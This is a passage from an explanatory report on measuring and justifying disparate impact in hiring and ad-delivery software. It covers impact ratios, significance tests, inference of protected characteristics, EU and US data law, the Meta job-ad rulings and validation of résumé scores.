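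When nearly everybody passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than the other. Boston's police department used to test officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, against 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court still held that the Black officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

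When places are scarce, rejection rates have the opposite weakness: they can make a large gap look small. In the example's top 20, the software leaves out 93.75% of women and 87.5% of men, even though men are twice as likely to be selected. It's worth computing both selection and rejection rates.

### How the rule became a metric

Many engineers first encounter the four-fifths rule as a line of code. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 of the majority's. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain how this definition differs from the regulation. The definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, while the regulation treats it as evidence that an agency might act on. The definition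 also applies to any decision, not only to employment, reduces several racial groups to two, and compares the minority with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

That last change can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority group, 50% of a second group and 36% of a third. The regulation requires comparing the third group with the second, which gives a ratio of 0.72, so the third group fails. It would have passed if compared with the majority, with a ratio of 0.90.

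Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness toolkits, the software packages that compute these metrics, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn gave no threshold, but at least one data scientist who used it borrowed the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit. The survey dates from early 2022, and the packages may have changed since.

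A ratio can't define disparate impact, since it leaves out causation, justification and alternatives, but calling it irrelevant to a legal finding goes too far. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court noted that minority firefighters had passed at about half the white rate, well below the EEOC's 80% standard, and agreed that this was enough for an initial case against the city. The ratio is a reasonable first check of a US hiring tool. It has no legal standing for a German lender, even though the toolkit's documentation implies that it does.

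### Testing for chance

Even software that took no account of sex, or of anything related to it, would usually produce some gap. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce one at least as large as the gap in the data. For two selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with an overall rate of p, the usual statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

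In the example, the men's rate is 12.5%, the women's is 6.25% and the overall rate is 10%. Dividing the difference of 6.25 percentage points by a standard error of 4.33 gives z = 1.44. Chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5%, which corresponds to a z of at least 1.96. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court similarly wrote that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make chance a suspect explanation. As with FA\*IR, the top 20 passes this test but fails the four-fifths rule.

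Suppose the employer has ten times as many applicants and selects 150 of 1,200 men and 50 of 800 women. The ratio is still 0.50, but z rises to 4.56, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200,000 tries.

The result for 200 applicants doesn't show that the software is fair. If the software halves women's chances in the long run, a test on 200 applicants will miss this about seven times in ten. The EEOC says it relies mainly on the ratio because even a large real difference often falls short of statistical significance in a small sample. The 15% is the chance that a sex-blind process would produce a difference at least this large, not the probability that the software is fair. An auditor who already knows that the software penalises employment gaps has another reason to doubt that the process is sex-blind.

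The agencies also use a check for small employers that needs no statistics. They generally won't act on a gap that one different hiring choice would have reversed, unless the same pattern continues over time. In the EEOC's example, a company hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the white rate. If the company had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher.

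The top 20 result is more robust than that, because four men would have to be exchanged for four women before women did better than men. But exchanging only two would lift the ratio from 0.50 to 0.81, enough to turn a failing list into a passing one.

### Fisher's exact test

The z formula is an approximation that works poorly when numbers are small. Fisher's exact test instead counts the possible draws from the actual pool, as hyperFA\*IR does. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of ten women. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from 30. Of these, 4,845 include no women and 11,400 include exactly one. A random draw would therefore select one woman or none 59% of the time, so the ratio of 0.67 is very weak evidence that the selection favored men.

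Under Fisher's test, a random draw of the top 20 would include five or fewer women 11.3% of the time. Including equally unlikely results in women's favour raises this to 23%, compared with 15% from the z formula. The gap isn't significant under either test. When the two tests lead to different conclusions, a court has to choose between them on the facts of the case, as Watkins and colleagues point out.

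### Practical significance

Large samples cause the reverse problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a software company scores a million men and a million women, and 10.0% of the men and 9.9% of the women pass, then z is 2.36, even though the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.99.

This is why the guidelines also call for practical significance when the ratio is above 0.8. They don't define it, and the appeals court in the Boston case declined to make it a separate requirement for claimants, partly because nobody had offered a clear test. One useful measure is the shortfall, the number of extra places a group would need to reach the same rate as everyone else. The shortfall is three women in the top 20 and 500 women at the big software company. The second figure may seem large as a number of people but small as a proportion, since it is one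 woman in 2,000.

### Trying many cut-offs

These calculations assume that someone chose the cut-off before looking at the results. If the software treats men and women alike, each test still has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Tests at different cut-offs on a single list count many of the same people, so the risk is lower than 64% but still well above 5%. If a claimant tries every cut-off and reports only the worst, that result is much weaker evidence than the same gap at a cut-off chosen in advance.

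The standard fix, which FA\*IR also uses, is to require stronger evidence. With three cut-offs, a simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 2.39. In the example, the z values at cut-offs of 20, 50 and 100 are 1.44, 0.67 and 0.58, all well below that threshold.

If a test is inconclusive, collecting more data is better than looking for another cut-off. The guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Ten hiring rounds like the example would provide the 2,000 applicants needed for a z of 4.56, as long as the jobs and the software stayed much the same.

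### Statistical evidence in the EU

Under EU law, national courts decide whether a gap is large enough. Nicole Seymour-Smith lost her job in Britain and could not claim unfair dismissal, because the law then required two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice held in *Seymour-Smith* (1999) that these figures did not appear to show a "considerably smaller percentage" of women, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. In 2000 the House of Lords held by three to two that the persistent gap was large enough, but upheld the rule as justified.

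The later directives replaced that wording with "particular disadvantage", and in *CHEZ* the Court explained that the disadvantage need not be serious or obvious. In *Seymour-Smith* it had also told judges to check that the figures cover enough people and don't reflect chance or a short-term effect. A significance test can check for chance, but no particular test is compulsory.

Judges must also decide whom to compare. A Danish finance company, Jyske Finans, required extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, complained of ethnic discrimination. He lost at the Court of Justice in 2017 because place of birth alone did not establish ethnic origin and he had not shown that a particular ethnic group did worse. Comparing customers by birthplace would have shown a large gap, but for a group that the directive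 doesn't protect. Similar disputes arise in the United States. Watkins and colleagues describe a claim that a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women. The right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or with that of New York City.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell conclude from European cases that no metric can replace a court's judgment. In each case, judges decide which group is disadvantaged, which group to compare it with and what level of harm matters, often by common sense and sometimes without statistics. Legislators deliberately gave them this flexibility. Developers therefore have no settled rule to encode, and a developer who picks a threshold is making a choice that EU law gives to judges.

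This is persuasive as a description of the case law, but it doesn't show that the courts could never adopt a rule of thumb. US agencies adopted one while leaving the final judgment to the courts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still want companies to compute a standard statistic, so that judges have something consistent to interpret.

### Conditional demographic disparity

One proposed statistic, conditional demographic disparity, starts by comparing a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected. If women are 60% of those rejected and 27% of those selected, the disparity is 33 percentage points. The auditor then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for.

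Suppose an employer is hiring forklift drivers and office clerks:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 42 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
| Clerk | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Both | 44 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 60% | 27% | 33 points |

Each job had 100 applicants, so the average disparity within jobs is 4 points. Most of the 33 points arose because women mainly applied to be clerks, and few applicants of either sex got through for that job. Peter Bickel and colleagues found the same pattern in Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, but women tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into.

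The average can also hide disparities in individual jobs. Women who applied to be drivers succeeded at 0.76 times the men's rate, but if women applying to be clerks had enjoyed a correspondingly large advantage, the average would have shown no disparity. The auditor should report the figure for each job as well as the average.

Choosing what to condition on is a harder problem. In *Griggs*, conditioning on diplomas and test results would have removed the disparity, but only by assuming that Duke Power's requirements were legitimate, which was the question before the Court. Conditioning on years of experience in the warehouse example raises a similar problem, because that measure already penalizes employment gaps. An employer could also add conditions until each comparison included too few people to detect a disparity.

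Leaving out every condition isn't neutral either, since it attributes to the software disparities that come from where people chose to apply. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would let the courts decide which conditions are legitimate. Until they do, an employer can report the disparity with and without each condition and explain why it thinks the condition belongs.

Conditioning on the job applied for assumes that men and women had the same chance to hear about both jobs. If a platform had shown the driver advertisement almost entirely to men, the 4-point gap would leave out the most important difference, which is in who saw the advertisement.

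### Job advertisements on Facebook

The campaign group Global Witness tested for this. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral words and pictures, and paid to advertise them on Facebook in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group asked only that Facebook show the advertisements to adults in each country, and it chose the setting that aims for clicks, so Facebook's software decided which adults saw them.

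The Dutch complaint cited advertisements for receptionist jobs, which had an audience that was 97% women, and for mechanic jobs, which had an audience that was 96% men, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. Ekklesia, a British news site, adds that men made up 79% of the Dutch audience for a chef's job. Across all six countries, the audience was 90.9% men for mechanic jobs and 78.6% women for preschool teacher jobs.

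These figures are shares of an audience, so calculating an impact ratio from them requires a guess about the proportions of men and women on Facebook. If men and women use it in equal numbers, the mechanic advertisement has a ratio of about 0.04. If only a third of users were women, the ratio would still be about 0.08. A dispute about the comparison group could decide a case like *Seymour-Smith*, but it would be unlikely to decide one like this unless Meta persuaded a court to count only qualified mechanics.

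A significance test would treat each viewer as independent, but Facebook's software learns from clicks, so a few early clicks by men might lead it to show an advertisement to more men. Repeating the experiment with other jobs and in other countries is therefore more informative than adding viewers to one advertisement. The results followed the same stereotypes in each country, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

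On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Meta wasn't the employer, but the Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service under Dutch equality law, as Prakken d'Oliveira reports. The test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it. The Institute added that Meta had a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and counteract it.

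Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm". That admission might have supported a claim of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. Meta pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this didn't rebut the test, because the advertiser in the test hadn't targeted by gender.

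The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025 after a complaint based on the French part of the test. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither decision is legally binding, although a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings. The French watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. If a company ignores its recommendations, the watchdog can order specific measures and then publish a report naming the company, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026).

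Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, one of the Dutch complainants, discussed the case in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The test had also found that some age groups saw the advertisements more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor suspects that ethnic origin also affects who sees a job. The campaigners couldn't check this because their results broke down the audience only by sex and age.

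## Obtaining data on protected groups

Auditors of hiring and lending software often lack data on protected groups, just as the Dutch campaigners lacked data on ethnic origin. Auditors can't calculate a group metric without knowing who belongs to which group, but a job application rarely states the applicant's race, religion or disability. An employer that asks may break the law or alarm applicants, who can't see what it does with the answers. Auditors can instead infer group membership from other data, but this introduces errors that can change the result of an audit.

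### Asking people

Self-report is usually the most accurate source for the people who answer. Until late 2005, the US EEOC preferred that employers record an employee's race by looking at them, and it then switched to preferring self-identification (EEOC, 2026). Visual identification still makes some sense when a person makes the decision, because a recruiter who rejects someone over a photograph acts on the race he perceives. Software that scores employment history does not use the applicant's appearance, so the applicant's own answer is probably the better label.

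Missing answers are the main weakness of self-reported data. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for jobs, and the employer selects 10 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.50. The employer then sends every applicant a questionnaire asking their race. In both groups, 80% of the successful applicants reply, but only 20% of the others do. The replies therefore show 8 of 26 Black applicants and 16 of 32 white applicants being selected. The ratio rises to 0.62, even though Black and white applicants with the same outcome were equally likely to reply. Comparing odds avoids this error, because Black applicants' odds of selection are 0.44 times white applicants' odds in both the full data and the replies. But if rejected Black applicants are less willing to reply than rejected white applicants, the odds comparison will be wrong too.

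US employers may ask applicants about race if they keep the answers away from whoever makes the decision. Federal rules, by contrast, require lenders to ask mortgage applicants about race, ethnicity and sex, but generally forbid these questions for car loans and credit cards. A regulator that suspects discrimination in car loans therefore has to work out borrowers' race some other way.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

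The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed for health research in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which paid $98 million to settle. Meta has used a version to check who sees housing advertisements.

The calculation combines two clues. An invented example with only two groups shows how:

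1. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white.
2. The auditor looks up what share of each group's national population lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, and the neighbourhood has 1,000 of each, it contains 25 of every million Black residents and 5 of every million white residents.
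3. Multiplying the clues gives 0.40 × 25 = 10 for Black and 0.60 × 5 = 3 for white.
4. Dividing each result by their total gives a 77% probability that the applicant is Black and 23% that the applicant is white.

In general, for a surname s, a neighbourhood g and a race r,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood of 100 Black and 1,900 white residents would have only a 15% probability of being Black.

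The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, whose surnames are often distinctive, than for Native Americans or people of more than one race. It can also mislead when someone takes a spouse's surname.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Random errors in inferring group membership make the groups' selection rates look more alike. Suppose an employer's tool selects 20% of 1,000 Black applicants and 30% of 1,000 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. An inference method labels 75% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to who gets selected. The people it labels Black are 750 Black and 250 white applicants, of whom the tool selected 225. Of the 1,000 people it labels white, the tool selected 275. The measured ratio is 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears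 to pass.

Errors related to the outcome can instead exaggerate the gap. Say that half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the software selects 10%, and the other half live elsewhere, where it selects 30%. All the white applicants live elsewhere too, and the software also selects 30% of them. The true ratio is still 0.67. A method that relies heavily on addresses may label only the first half as Black and everyone else as white, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The gap in selection rates appears to double, from 10 to 20 percentage points, because the method has counted the more successful Black applicants as white. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen and colleagues, analyses this kind of error and explains why, in lending data, inferred race can exaggerate a gap as well as hide it.

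An auditor can reduce some of the error by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each applicant to a single race. The applicant with a 77% probability of being Black then counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one. The auditor still can't separate the effect of race from the effect of address when the software penalises the same neighbourhoods that the method uses to infer race. The Illinois retailer with the postcode bonus would have this problem.

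### Estimating a group's share of a list

An auditor who wants to know how many women are in the top 100 doesn't need to know which people they are. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, use this to correct the count. The simplest correction they describe starts with people who have volunteered their group. The auditor uses them to measure how often a classifier correctly labels women as women (the true positive rate) and how often it mislabels men as women (the false positive rate). Then

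estimated share of women = (share labelled women − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For example, a classifier that recognises 80% of women but also labels 10% of men as women might label 380 of 1,000 applicants, and 31 of the top 100, as women. These labels give an impact ratio of 0.73. Correcting for the classifier's errors with the formula gives 400 women among the applicants and 30 in the top 100, for a true ratio of 0.64.

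The correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the ranked list as among the volunteers. The rates will probably differ when the list comes from a recruiter's search. If the classifier treats nursing experience as a sign that someone is a woman, it will mislabel men far more often in a search for nurses than among the site's users in general. Jaenich and colleagues therefore divide the volunteers into two sets. They train the classifier on one set, run each recruiter's search on the other, and calculate a separate correction for each search from the error rates among the volunteers it ranks highest.

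They tested the method on a standard collection for fair-ranking research, where it gave better estimates than earlier methods across several characteristics. The method can also handle more than two groups, unlike an earlier correction by Azin Ghazimatin and colleagues (2022). But the collection consists of Wikipedia articles, so the test didn't involve people choosing whether to disclose their ethnicity. On a hiring site, people who volunteer this information may differ from everyone else in ways that running the same search doesn't fix.

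Small lists are a problem for any correction of this kind. If the same classifier labels one person in a top 20 as a woman, the formula gives an estimate of −7% women. The method is therefore more useful for a platform that can combine thousands of searches than for an employer with one vacancy. It also can't identify which candidates a ranking harmed.

### Sensitive data in European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a company can use them on an ordinary legal basis. This makes an audit by sex much easier than one by ethnicity.

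Inferring sensitive data instead of asking for it doesn't avoid the prohibition. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. The court held that a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation and so counted as sensitive data. An employer that estimates ethnicity from surnames has at least as much reason to expect Article 9 to apply.

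Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. He and his colleagues conclude that an employer generally can't rely on consent to monitor its hiring software. The UK, which kept a version of the GDPR, has an express exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, so a British employer can obtain the same data more easily.

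Article 10(5) of the AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the sensitive data, restrict reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data.

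This permission covers the data used to train, validate and test a system before launch. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring the system afterwards, but, as He and colleagues point out, Article 10(5) gives them no right to use sensitive data for that purpose. An employer that only deploys the system gets no permission.

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would extend this permission to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk, and would relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Parliament and the Council accepted the extension in their May 2026 agreement but restored strict necessity. The extension helps an employer that wants to test a tool itself, but whether it also covers routine monitoring of live rankings is less clear, because the permitted purpose is still tied to the biases that Article 10 requires providers to look for in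 their data.

### Trusted third parties and secure computation

He and his colleagues propose that an independent third party collect candidates' answers without the employer's involvement. The third party would ask only after candidates know their results, so refusing can't affect whether they get the job. That timing makes consent more convincing in law, but it also risks the error in the questionnaire example, where successful applicants replied more often than rejected ones.

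An ordinary third party still holds a file of people's ethnicity and sexual orientation, which somebody could steal or misuse. Multi-party computation removes the readable file by splitting each answer between two or more organisations. In a simplified version, the answer is 1 for a candidate who belongs to a minority and 0 for everyone else. To split a 1, the candidate's browser picks a random number, say 637, and sends it to the platform, then sends 364 to the third party. The two numbers add up to 1,001, and the system keeps only the last three digits of any sum, which leaves 1. Because the first number is random, neither number alone reveals the answer.

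To count the minority candidates in the top 100, the platform and the third party each add up their own numbers for everyone in the top 100. They then add the two totals together and keep the last three digits. Doing the same for the full candidate pool gives them everything they need to calculate an impact ratio.

The total can still reveal too much. If the platform asked for totals for the top 100 and then the top 101, the difference would reveal the answer of the person in place 101. A working system has to refuse such requests, as well as requests for totals on very small groups. Differential privacy also hides individuals' answers, by adding random noise to the totals, but the noise can badly distort results for small lists. In the 200-applicant example, noise that removed two women from the count in the top 20 would almost halve the impact ratio, to 0.26.

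The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses the method to compare pay by sex and race without seeing any employer's figures. He and colleagues built a version for hiring and tested it with a monitoring dashboard at InfoJobs, which has more than 10 million candidates and about 60,000 active companies. The trial showed that the system can run on a large commercial platform, and it led to minor changes in the protocol. The system still depends on candidates providing their data, and the InfoJobs team warned that distrust could leave that data sparse and biased. The team also wanted the dashboard to state how many candidates each metric needs.

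| Method | Main source of error | Legal position | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report to the employer | Missing answers | Doubtful for sensitive data in the EU; allowed in US hiring but restricted in lending | Employer holds each answer |
| Inference from name and address | Wrong labels, often related to where people live | Probably sensitive data in the EU; widely used in the US | People can't refuse or correct a label they don't know about |
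| Estimated group shares | Unusual volunteers, small lists | Needs a lawful sample of volunteers, and inference about everyone else | No need to keep individual labels |
| Trusted third party | Missing answers | Stronger basis for consent in the EU | Third party holds each answer |
| Secure computation | Missing answers | As for a third party | Nobody holds readable answers, but small totals can reveal them |

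### The EEOC's demographic reports

The United States has collected workforce data by race and sex since 1966. Private employers with at least 100 staff file a yearly form, the EEO-1, that counts their employees by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. The form typically covers more than 50 million people at 73,000 employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). On 21 July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the form, voted two to one to propose ending it, along with five similar reports from unions, schools, governments and others.

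The EEO-1 counts employees rather than applicants, so an investigator can't use it to calculate a ranking tool's impact ratio. But it can show that a company employs far fewer women than its competitors do in the same kind of job, which gives the investigator a reason to ask how the company ranks applicants.

Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that the EEO-1 and related reports encourage employers to manage their workforce by race and sex. The proposed rule adds the constitutional argument that forcing employers to classify workers by race is lawful only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and that collecting data from companies nobody has accused fails this test. Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) notes that Lucas also put the cost to employers at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the agency could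 still demand data in an investigation.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that there was no evidence that filing the reports makes employers discriminate. "Discrimination does not go away just because you erase the data," she said, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. She argued that the reports reveal patterns that individual complaints miss.

Kotagal has the better argument about software. An investigation usually needs a complaint, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to file one. The constitutional argument also mistakenly equates counting people with treating them differently. In a 2007 case on school places, Justice Kennedy wrote separately that tracking statistics by race probably would not need such a strict justification. Lucas's worry about incentives is more plausible, but the ban on disparate treatment already addresses it, as it does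 the Office of Legal Counsel's similar worry.

Most speakers at the public hearing on 11 August opposed the proposal, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rolling Back Certain Workforce Data Requirements, but Employer Obligations Remain* (2026). Comments closed on 24 August. Employers are still legally required to file the reports until the agency issues a final rule, but the EEOC had already stopped collecting them. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Committee Members Letter to EEOC Chair Lucas Regarding EEO-1* complained that the agency had failed to open the 2026 round, which would have collected employers' 2025 figures.

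The proposal would also end the duty to keep records for these reports. Reed Smith's *What's New in U.S. Employment Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that private employers would still have to keep general personnel records for a year, and longer if someone brings a charge. But those records don't have to include race. State law may still require the data. California, for instance, makes larger employers report pay by race, ethnicity and sex.

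### Disability, religion and sexual orientation

Even if the EEO-1 survives, it leaves out most protected characteristics. The EEOC acknowledges that it has never required reports under the Americans with Disabilities Act, although Congress empowered it to. The Act also generally forbids employers to ask about disability before making a job offer. Federal contractors, as an exception, must invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled, but DCI Consulting's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind EEO-1 Reports* notes that the government has proposed to drop the form they use.

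Inferring religion or sexual orientation is a poor substitute for asking. A name is sometimes a clue to religion, but nothing on an ordinary application reliably indicates sexual orientation, and software that guessed it could expose someone who has told nobody at work. People also have more reason to leave questions about these characteristics blank. If 2% of 200 applicants say they are gay, the auditor has four people to analyse and no way to know how many other gay applicants chose not to answer.

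Disability poses a further problem because a single selection rate for disabled applicants combines people whom the software affects differently. A timed typing test might exclude applicants with arthritis but not affect deaf applicants, and the average could still look acceptable. The employer can learn more by having people with different impairments try the test, without recording which actual applicants are disabled.

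## Justifying a ranking that disadvantages a group

An employer whose software puts women in the top 20 at half the rate of men hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it may have to justify the ranking. To do so, it needs evidence that higher-ranked applicants are likely to be better at the warehouse job. The impact ratio doesn't provide that evidence, because it would be 0.50 whether or not the software had found the best workers.

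### What counts as a justification

Under Title VII, the employer has to show that the ranking is job related and consistent with business necessity. This usually requires evidence of validity, meaning that the score measures or predicts how well people do the job. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, give the fullest official account of that evidence. They treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in some other way that federal law allows. They do not accept several substitutes that software companies often offer, including promotional literature, testimonials and figures on how many employers use the product.

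An employer may rely on a validity study from the software company if the job studied involves substantially the same work as the job being filled. A study of call-centre staff wouldn't help the retailer defend a ranking of warehouse applicants. The software company's study should normally also examine fairness for each group that matters in the employer's labour market.

EU courts ask whether the employer has a legitimate aim and whether the ranking is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Marie-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres tall, applied to a Greek police academy that required every candidate to be at least 1.70. The rule excluded far more women than men. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that police officers must be fit for duty, but it doubted that height was a good guide to fitness and noted that the academy could test candidates' physical ability directly. The height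 rule had much the same flaw as Duke Power's diploma requirement, since both were used in place of measuring the relevant ability.

EU law has no counterpart to the Uniform Guidelines, so employers don't have to produce any particular kind of study. A validity study would still be good evidence that a ranking is appropriate, but it wouldn't settle whether the ranking is necessary. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharers in the Irish civil service, the Court of Justice held that an employer can't justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would be more expensive. This matters for ranking software because employers often use it mainly to reduce the number of applications recruiters have to read.

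### Three ways to validate a résumé score

The guidelines accept three kinds of validity. Suppose the retailer's model reads each applicant's résumé and gives it a score out of 100.

Criterion validity means that scores predict some measure of performance, which psychologists call the criterion. The retailer could score a batch of applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and a year later compare the scores with each worker's packing errors. The guidelines generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level. They set no minimum correlation, but a weak correlation from a large sample is subject to close review if the adverse impact is large. With 2,000 workers, a correlation of 0.05 would be significant, but the higher scorer of two workers picked at random would be the better performer only about 52% of the time.

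The guidelines also warn that choosing the best weights for one sample makes a test look more valid than it is, a problem engineers now call overfitting. They suggest a large sample or cross-validation as a safeguard. A trained model consists largely of weights chosen in this way, so the retailer should test it on workers whose records were not used in training. If the retailer hired mostly high scorers, the correlation among them will usually be weaker than it would be among all applicants. The guidelines allow a statistical adjustment for this if the employer also reports the unadjusted figure.

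Content validity means that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a forklift driving test is for a forklift driver. A résumé only describes work, but an employer may give credit for experience if the tasks in the earlier job closely resemble those in the new one. The retailer could therefore probably use content validity to defend points for forklift experience. It would have much more trouble defending points for unbroken employment. Under the guidelines, employers can't rely on content validity for traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, or for skills that people will learn on the job.

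Construct validity covers traits like these. If the software infers "reliability" from the wording of a résumé, the retailer has to define reliability, show that the software measures it, and show that it matters to important parts of the job. This generally also requires criterion studies, and the guidelines call the whole effort "extensive and arduous". The scores that companies sell for leadership or cultural fit are therefore the hardest kind to defend.

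### Why rank order needs stronger evidence

An employer that uses a pass mark assumes that applicants above it can do the job. An employer that ranks applicants also assumes that the one in tenth place will probably do the job better than the one in thirtieth. Under section 5(G) of the guidelines, evidence that supports a pass mark may therefore be too weak to support a ranking. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a pass mark, the employer needs enough evidence to support the ranking.

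The 200-applicant list shows when this rule applies. Suppose the employer can prove that everyone in the top 50 would do the job well enough. If it chose 20 interviewees from those 50 at random, it would invite 12.8 men and 7.2 women on average, an impact ratio of 0.84. Inviting the first 20 in order gives a ratio of 0.50. The employer would need evidence that the first 20 are likely to be better workers than the next 30.

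The leading case on this point began on 30 June 1979, when New York City gave a multiple-choice test to 36,797 people who wanted to join its police force. The city took those who passed in order of their scores and put them through medical, physical, psychological and background checks. Associations of Black and Hispanic officers sued. According to Judge Jon Newman's opinion in *Guardians Ass'n of New York City Police Dept., Inc. v. Civil Service* (1980), officials identified 42 tasks that new officers perform, asked 5,600 officers to rate them, and used the 2,600 replies to decide how many of the test's 100 questions to devote to each of five abilities. But officers wrote many of the questions without seeing the list of tasks or the descriptions of the abilities.

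*Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011) calls the appeals court's approach "functional." The city needed a suitable job analysis, reasonably competent examiners, content related to the work, and a scoring system that could identify the people better able to do it, but the court didn't insist on perfect compliance with the guidelines.

The scoring was a particular problem because two-thirds of the passing scores in *Guardians* fell from 94 to 97, as Judge Pierre Leval (1989) explains in the later case *Cuesta v. New York Office of Court Administration*. One lucky guess could therefore move a candidate past a large part of the list. According to a later ruling extracted in Syfert's *Guardians Ass'n of the New York City Police Dep't, Inc*, ranking candidates by score was permissible only if the test was valid enough that a lead of a point or two suggested a better police officer.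 The court agreed that the city's use of the test violated Title VII, but it threw out a remedy that included a 50% quota for minority hiring.

Some state and local laws require public employers to hire in rank order. Complying with such a law is not a defence to a discrimination claim, because those laws generally rest on the assumption that the test is valid, and federal law prevails in any conflict, as the EEOC explains.

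### Measurement error in a score

Every score contains some error, and its size determines how much a small difference means. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 5 points and a standard error of measurement of 2. If one candidate could take many equivalent versions, about two-thirds of her scores would fall within 2 points of her average. When an employer compares two candidates, the errors in both scores matter, so the standard error of the difference is

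√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

Two equally able candidates' scores would then differ by 2 points or more nearly half the time. An employer would need a gap of about 5.5 points for the usual 95% confidence in a difference, so nobody could reliably distinguish a candidate who scored 94 from one who scored 97.

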